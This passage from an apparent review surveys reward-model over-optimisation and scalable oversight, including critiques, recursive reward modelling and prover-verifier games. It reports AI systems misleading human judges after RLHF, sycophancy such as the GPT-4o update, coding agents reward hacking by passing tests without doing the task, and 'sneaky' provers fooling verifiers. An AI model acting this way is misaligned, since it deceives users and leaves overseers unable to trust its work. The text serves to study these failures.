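These results show that the available checks miss much of what people want, but no experiment in the paper compares checking a program with writing one on the same task, so they don't show that checking is harder. The argument also compares writing a plausible program with reliably confirming that it is correct. Writing a correct program is still difficult. The team's best-supervised policy solved about 60% of the tasks on three standard benchmarks without using shortcuts.

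Checking can also help more at some steps than at others. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that checking a coding agent's proposed actions does nothing at some steps and makes its choices worse at others. Checking only the steps that close out a task, which were 4% of all steps, raised the cost by 29% and led to a success rate of 76.6%. Checking at regular intervals did not give the same benefit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when code arrives faster than people can check it. The study followed 802 developers at a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of their *pull requests*, the proposed changes that colleagues normally review before a company adopts them. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer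 had about twice as many to handle. Each still commented on roughly three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Automated review replaced part of the human work.

At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reversions, so the share of changes that were later reverted, or undone, fell by about a fifth. This counts against the idea that weaker human checking soon leads to a lot of bad code. But developers only revert a change after someone notices a problem, and people may notice fewer problems when review is less careful. The study gives a similar warning about the share of pull requests that the company accepted, which held steady while the review process was changing.

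Reviewers elsewhere are also paying less attention to each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on code with no sign of AI use. The decline therefore can't be only a response to AI-written code, and may be because reviewers have more to read.

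## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect judge

A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on answers chosen for their high scores. Stiennon and colleagues found this when they trained several summarisation policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written references. The summaries improved under light optimisation. As the policies moved further from their starting point, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. When the team selected summaries by their ROUGE scores instead, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

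A judge's measured accuracy is an average over typical answers. Choosing the top-scoring answer favours good answers, but also answers the judge overrates, even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had a small Claude model write 32 solutions to each of a set of programming problems and score them without running them. They then ran the solutions to find their true quality. On average, the most overrated of the 32 solutions to a problem scored 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had been trying to solve the problem each time.

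### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy.

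Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. In best-of-N, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the height of the peak and the distance the policy moves before reaching it.

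For best-of-N, the divergence is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the scores using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it still predicted them well when tested up to $N=60{,}000$.

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In RL, $\alpha$ barely changed with proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

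Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. The formula for RL also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

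$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about half. The result also suggests how far to optimise. The divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the comparisons justifies an increase of only about 0.7.

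Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score rose with the number of comparisons, $M$, roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ is weaker. The two fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy (an $R^2$ of 0.992 compared with 0.990), though $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better for the larger ones. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges or with policies trained by RL.

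### A judge with random errors

In the simplest model of an imperfect judge, over-optimisation never happens. Suppose that true quality $G$ and the judge's score $P$ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is $r$. Then

$$G=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $P$. Best-of-N chooses the answer with the highest $P$. The choice depends only on the scores, so it reveals nothing about $Z$, which still averages 0 for the chosen answer. The expected quality of that answer is therefore

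$$\mathbb E[G_{\text{chosen}}]=r\,\mathbb E[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)].$$

A perfect judge has $r=1$, so an imperfect judge gives exactly $r$ times a perfect judge's gain, for every $N$. Reddy M and Karmakar prove this result. In their simulation with 4,096 answers, a judge with $r=0.5$ gave 50.2% of a perfect judge's gain.

An imperfect judge needs many more samples to match a perfect one. A perfect judge choosing from 16 answers gains 1.77 standard deviations, while a judge with $r=0.5$ has to choose from nearly 3,000 to gain as much. But quality keeps rising as the number of samples $N$ grows, so the worst consequence of this kind of error is wasted computing.

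Gao and colleagues made a similar calculation and concluded that random noise could not explain why their gold scores eventually fell. They think the main cause is that the proxy misjudges answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

### A judge with a loophole

A rare but large error can undo the benign result even when the correlation is high. Suppose the judge scores answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 to its score. These answers are of exactly average quality, which is 0. The correlation between score and quality is still about 0.95, so the formula predicts 95% of a perfect judge's gain. The table compares this prediction with the true average quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations:

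| Answers to choose from | Perfect judge | Predicted from r = 0.95 | Judge with the loophole | Random errors, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.09 | 1.19 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.67 | 0.00 | 1.93 |

The trick is unlikely to appear among 16 answers but almost certain to appear among 10,000, and the judge chooses it whenever it appears. With 10,000 answers, this judge therefore ends up worse than one whose scores are mostly noise, even though it looks much better on ordinary answers.

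Reddy M and Karmakar also found that a verifier's correlation with true quality was a poor guide to how well it selected candidates. A verifier for small programs had a correlation of about 0.5 but achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's result with 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 0.74 with 32 candidates, because they were good at identifying the best candidates. True quality peaked and then dropped in the simplest set of programs, but only levelled off in a richer one.

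RL can exploit rare errors more directly than best-of-N, because it can make a rare answer common. The KL penalty for doing so is small. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. In general, the penalty grows with the logarithm of how rare the answer was. If the judge's errors grow faster than this logarithm as answers get rarer, a policy can get very high reward by occasionally producing overrated answers and otherwise behaving as it did before.

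Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with such *heavy-tailed* errors, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true quality. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring, but only about what happens in the limit. The error from the loophole in the table is also light-tailed, since it never exceeds 10. True quality would recover once the sample contained an honest answer scoring above 10, which takes about $10^{23}$ answers.

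### When the judge is a person

The gold model's labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment were correct by definition, but human labels can be wrong, and a policy trained on them may learn to produce answers that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In APPS, programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

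For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed people's judgements a great deal:

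| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first column, people judged the model's answers less accurately after its training than if they had tossed a coin. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programming answers, so they had not become careless. The trained model's arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the evaluators wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong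 answers misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later re-examination of the code in ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on how typical this result is. In the reading task, the training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage text, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. Because the policy could not learn to answer correctly either, persuasion was the main way left to earn reward.

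The critics reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges often cannot check everything. The critics did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. The original study is therefore still good evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward cannot track correctness, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so to this extent.

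### Sycophancy

People may also reward a model for agreeing with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimisation makes sycophancy worse. The ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is now the reward and $\beta$ the size of the penalty, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

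At the penalty of 0.05 used for the Reddit summaries, a score advantage of 0.1 makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. If every answer that agrees with a false belief has that advantage over the answers that correct it, a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree 65% of the time after optimisation. A model that was already confident of the facts would change much less, for example from agreeing 1% of the time to 7%.

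Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-N chose more sycophantic answers on those prompts and less sycophantic answers on the rest. This supports their explanation, because the effect of the same procedure depended on the reward.

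They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel the effect exactly. They proved that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model this way. The method also requires a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false and which answers agree with them.

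OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

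The tests before release also relied on imperfect judges. The model did well in automated evaluations, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the metrics are good. OpenAI also promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode.

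The people who wrote the prompts also gave the ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this makes sycophancy worse, because a user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it.

### Reward hacking in coding agents

Programs used as judges can have loopholes too. *Reward hacking* means meeting the formal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. It is hard to measure because a successful hack looks like a real solution. Researchers have recently tried three ways of detecting it.

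*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as they would in real use. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking, but part of it may come from ordinary bugs, since an agent can fail a hidden test without having exploited the visible ones.

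*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) instead searches the records of each run for signs of an exploit and independently recomputes the results to check whether the task was done. One of the 13 models it covers, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained by RL against exact checks and used an exploit in 13.9% of runs (confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%).

The third approach is to plant a loophole so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this for text-based games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extended it to 89 realistic coding tasks and released 2,225 recorded attempts. Detection no longer depends on anyone's judgement, but it misses agents that exploit loopholes other than the planted ones.

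### How far the remedies help

Christiano and colleagues found that a policy playing Pong could exploit a reward model that nobody updated with new labels. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much updating should help. If a developer collects new labels and retrains the reward model $k$ times over the same total distance $d$, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\ln k$. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. They did not test the estimate's assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

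Reddy M and Karmakar measured the effect on small programs. In each round they ran the programs that the verifier rated highest and retrained the verifier on the results. After 12 rounds, the selected programs scored 0.312, compared with 0.180 when the verifier stayed fixed. With a stronger verifier, the scores were 0.358 and 0.272. Labelling 300 programs that the verifier had selected was more useful than labelling 3,000 random ones. This advantage disappeared on real code, where the verifier was so weak that its choices were not informative.

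They also trained a policy with GRPO against a fixed reward model, and the reward kept climbing while the policy's true performance fell by 90%. When they instead kept retraining the reward model on results from running a tenth of the programs, true performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed model. These labels were all correct because they came from running code, but fresh labels from people would carry the same biases as the old ones.

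In Gao and colleagues' RL experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The policy moved less far, but its gold score at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty is still useful when nobody knows where the gold score peaks. In the study of direct alignment methods, penalising length failed to reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

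A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and give a low score to answers on which they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends this way of estimating uncertainty as a practical remedy. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles helped, including one from 2023 by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Disagreement can only reveal errors that the models do not share. If every model learned from the same labellers to favour answers that agree with the user, they will all overrate a sycophantic answer.

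**Stronger judges.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality peaked higher when the proxy was larger. Reddy M and Karmakar found a similar benefit when language models judged code. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the quality of a weaker Claude model's choices fell from 84% to 73% of what a perfect judge would have achieved. A stronger model's fell only from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judges that are better at reasoning are not necessarily more robust when a policy trains against them. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, showing the weaker Claude model a record of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate, while training a small correction model on the same kind of evidence reduced the error by 59%.

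A policy cannot train directly against a test it never sees, so hidden tests can reveal hacking that visible ones miss, as they did in SpecBench. They help most when they check something the visible tests don't. In Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluators' own tests were hidden from the model, but they resembled the simple tests used as its reward, and wrong programs still passed them. A hidden test also loses its value if developers repeatedly use it to choose between models, because this is a form of best-of-N selection.

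## Critiques and assistants that help people evaluate

Fresh labels can correct a reward model only if people judge the new answers correctly, which may be impractical for a long program or a whole novel. A model can help them judge, for example by summarising the work or pointing out possible flaws. Researchers call the general problem of supervising work that is hard for people to evaluate *scalable oversight*.

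### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed building up this help in stages, a method they call *recursive reward modelling*. People first train a model $A_1$ by ordinary reward modelling, on a task they can judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps them judge the outputs of a second model, $A_2$, which is learning a harder task. $A_2$ helps them judge $A_3$, and so on.

Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft closely would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job covers one aspect of the book and produces much less text than a novel, and most educated people could do it. People train the assistants by reward modelling and then use their reports to judge the drafts.

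The method works only if evaluation is easier than production at every level. Judging a novel with the help of the reports has to be easier than writing one, and judging a report has to be easier still. The second condition can fail, because someone may have to read the novel to check whether a plot summary is accurate, unless a further assistant breaks that job into smaller ones.

The assistants' jobs also have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks consistency, the model loses no reward for writing a book in which a character dies in chapter 3 and speaks in chapter 20. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for aspects the proposal leaves out.

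An error at one level can pass to the next. Suppose people prefer tidy plot summaries, so the plot assistant learns to leave out confusing scenes. Its summaries then make muddled drafts look good, and the novelist model learns to write muddled plots. If that model later helps people judge a harder task, they will rely on a model trained on bad judgements. If each level kept 95% of the accuracy of the level below, five steps would leave 77%. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow like this or models that look for each other's mistakes could keep them small.

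They also described the method in terms of logic. Ordinary reward modelling resembles a claim of the form $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$ ("there is an $x$ for which $\varphi$ holds"), where the policy proposes $x$ and a person checks it. Adding an assistant extends this to $\exists x\,\forall y\,\varphi(x,y)$, where $\varphi$ must hold for every $y$. For example, $x$ could be a program, $y$ an input, and $\varphi(x,y)$ the statement that the program handles that input correctly. Nobody can try every input, but an assistant can search for one that makes the program fail, and the person only has to check that one. Each further level of assistance adds another quantifier.

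### Summarising books by parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simple version of this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A fixed program cut each book into short passages. GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers wrote and compared summaries at each level, but they judged each summary only against the passage or summaries it was made from, so they could judge a summary of several chapters without reading the chapters. Having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

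For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated model-written summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 6 to just over 5% of the summaries by the best 175-billion-parameter model and a 5 to just over 15%. On average, that model's summaries were still much worse than the labellers' own, and they often read like lists of events.

The experiment also shows how errors pass from one summary to the next. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller judging the next summary up sees the proposal in the text being summarised and has no reason to object. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated errors. Some themes also disappear,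 because signs of growing love or resentment may be too slight to appear in any one chapter's summary.

Wu and colleagues also ran a comparison that Stiennon and colleagues had found too expensive. They had the same trained labellers write demonstration summaries of passages and compare pairs of summaries. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as demonstrations. Together, these results are better evidence than the Reddit study that a model can learn more from an hour of judging than from an hour of writing.

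### Critiques of summaries

A *critique* points out a particular flaw for the judge to look for, whereas a summary stands in for a work that the judge doesn't read. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models by imitation to critique short summaries that answered a question about a passage. They asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, sometimes planting a flaw that was hard to spot.

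Labellers found about 50% more flaws with help, in roughly the same time:

| | Alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted flaws are the best evidence, because the people who wrote them knew what the labellers should find. Help led labellers to find more flaws but did not make them more selective. The last two rows imply that they also submitted more invalid critiques, about 0.39 per summary with help compared with 0.23 without.

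Saunders and colleagues then asked whether models mention all the flaws they can detect. They compared three measures:

- **Generation** is the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Discrimination** is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
- **Critique** is the quality when the choice depends on the model's critiques instead, with a person deciding whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is.

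If a model is better at discrimination than at critique, it can detect some flaws that it does not explain to people. Models were better at discrimination for summaries and 3-SAT, but the reverse was true for addition and reading-comprehension questions. A program judged the critiques on the last three tasks, which were artificial. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. However, the gap between discrimination and critique did not close. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the models had relevant knowledge they did not put into words. They also noted that a discriminator can use cues such as writing style, which a critique would not mention.

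### CriticGPT: bugs found and bugs invented

OpenAI next trained critics with RLHF. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reviews code. Training began with a step called *tampering*, in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least one time in three. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings supplied the feedback for RLHF.

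Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they made fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and adding a bonus to the reward model's score for each passage of code that a critique highlighted. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques.

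Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug. A critic that catches 80 of them and reports a nonexistent bug in 30% of the other 900 programs gives 350 warnings, about 23% of them correct. A critic that catches 60 and reports a nonexistent bug in 10% of the others gives 150 warnings, 40% of them correct. Which critic produces better training data depends on how well people reject false warnings. McAleese and colleagues did not know the best balance between catching bugs and avoiding false warnings, because finding it would have meant collecting data and training a policy separately for each setting.

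Having people edit CriticGPT's critiques improved the trade-off between finding real bugs and inventing false ones. These teams found more real bugs than people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they invented fewer bugs but did not find more real ones.

The critic was also useful outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", then asked people to review the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The difference overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the first group contained only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false critique.

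The study measured the quality of critiques, not of policies trained with their help. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but warned that a critic could give every labeller the same bias.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train the policy to write answers that are easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

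Their remedy was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller verifier. The prover has two roles. In its "helpful" role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role it tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds. The prover then trains by RL against the new verifier. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that question and role, the prover's reward is

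$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The prover is meant to give a correct solution in the helpful role and an incorrect one in the sneaky role. It gets no reward for a correct solution that does not convince the verifier.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*.

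The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to read, though different training settings might have helped.

The flaws in the sneaky prover's solutions also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. The pilot study that found this had design problems, but it suggests that solutions that fool a small verifier can also fool a person. The method also needs an answer key during training, so it has not been shown to teach a model to write checkable solutions to problems nobody can mark.

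### One likely flaw, one check

A more recent method uses a critic to decide what to check. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, consider answers that must meet many criteria, such as a biography in which every fact should be true. If $R(x,y,c)$ is 1 when answer $y$ to question $x$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 when it does not, the answer is fully correct only if

$$\min_{c} R(x,y,c)=1.$$

Checking every criterion may take a lot of work, and it is impossible for a program that should work on every input. In RLAC, a trained critic picks the criterion the answer is most likely to fail, and an external validator checks only that criterion. The critic earns a reward if the answer fails, and the policy earns one if the answer passes. This has the same form as the two-level claim in recursive reward modelling, with the critic searching for $y$ and the validator replacing the person.

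RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. The same automatic fact-checker supplied the checks and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy that particular checker. In programming, RLAC averaged 56.6% across the benchmarks, slightly more than the 55.9% from training on a fixed set of tests, and it used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

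Two further experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model tested how much the method depends on an accurate validator and a trained critic. When the validator gave random verdicts, accuracy was 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. When the researchers froze the critic, accuracy reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a trained critic. But the policy achieved this partly by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with a trained critic. On code, a frozen critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% later, as the policy learned to avoid them.

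### Is a critique easier to check than the answer?

Saunders and colleagues assumed, like Wentworth's critics, that confirming a bug is easier than finding one. This is clearly true of some critiques. One program that CriticGPT reviewed was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it tested whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. Finding the flaw takes some experience, but anyone can see that "/safedir2" starts with "/safedir".

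A false critique can be much harder to check. If a critic says that a program fails on unusual inputs but gives no example, the reviewer has to show that no such input exists. That may take as much work as checking the program without help. RLAC avoids this by making the critic name something specific that a validator can test. No such test is available for a claim that an essay's argument is weak.

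Evidence suggests that people judge critiques inconsistently. In Saunders and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with each other about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, no more often than when comparing answers. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about critiques when they could see a description of a known bug. Critics trained without the tampering step, which plants bugs in the code, performed much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors judged critiques less consistently without a known bug. In ordinary use, people judging critiques have no planted bug or description to check against.

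Experts have similar trouble judging critiques of research. *PaperCritic* (2026) trains a model to review papers, with a reward that balances how many of its points are sound against how many of the reference points it finds. Three experts graded 226 review points on seven papers, and their agreement score was only 0.597. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But 92.3% of the human reviewers' points were correct, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower.

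People may also accept a model's view without checking it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with help from a fact-checking model. People relied on the model too much when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Seeing only the search results and quotations it had found helped them when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The best system used the model's verdict when the model was confident and otherwise asked people who had seen this evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. As people improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse at the task.

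A larger study found the same danger on tasks closer to safety work, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Some people saw up to three candidate answers with reasons. Others worked through subtasks, many of which the model had already filled in, much as an assistant in recursive reward modelling might do. The table gives the accuracy of majority verdicts, with questions sorted by whether the assisting model family had answered them correctly on its own:

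| | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change on questions the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Those corrections are the main reason to involve a person. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing cause and effect. Neither kind of help was a critique. A critique argues against an answer, so it might encourage more doubt, but people could defer to the critic just as readily.

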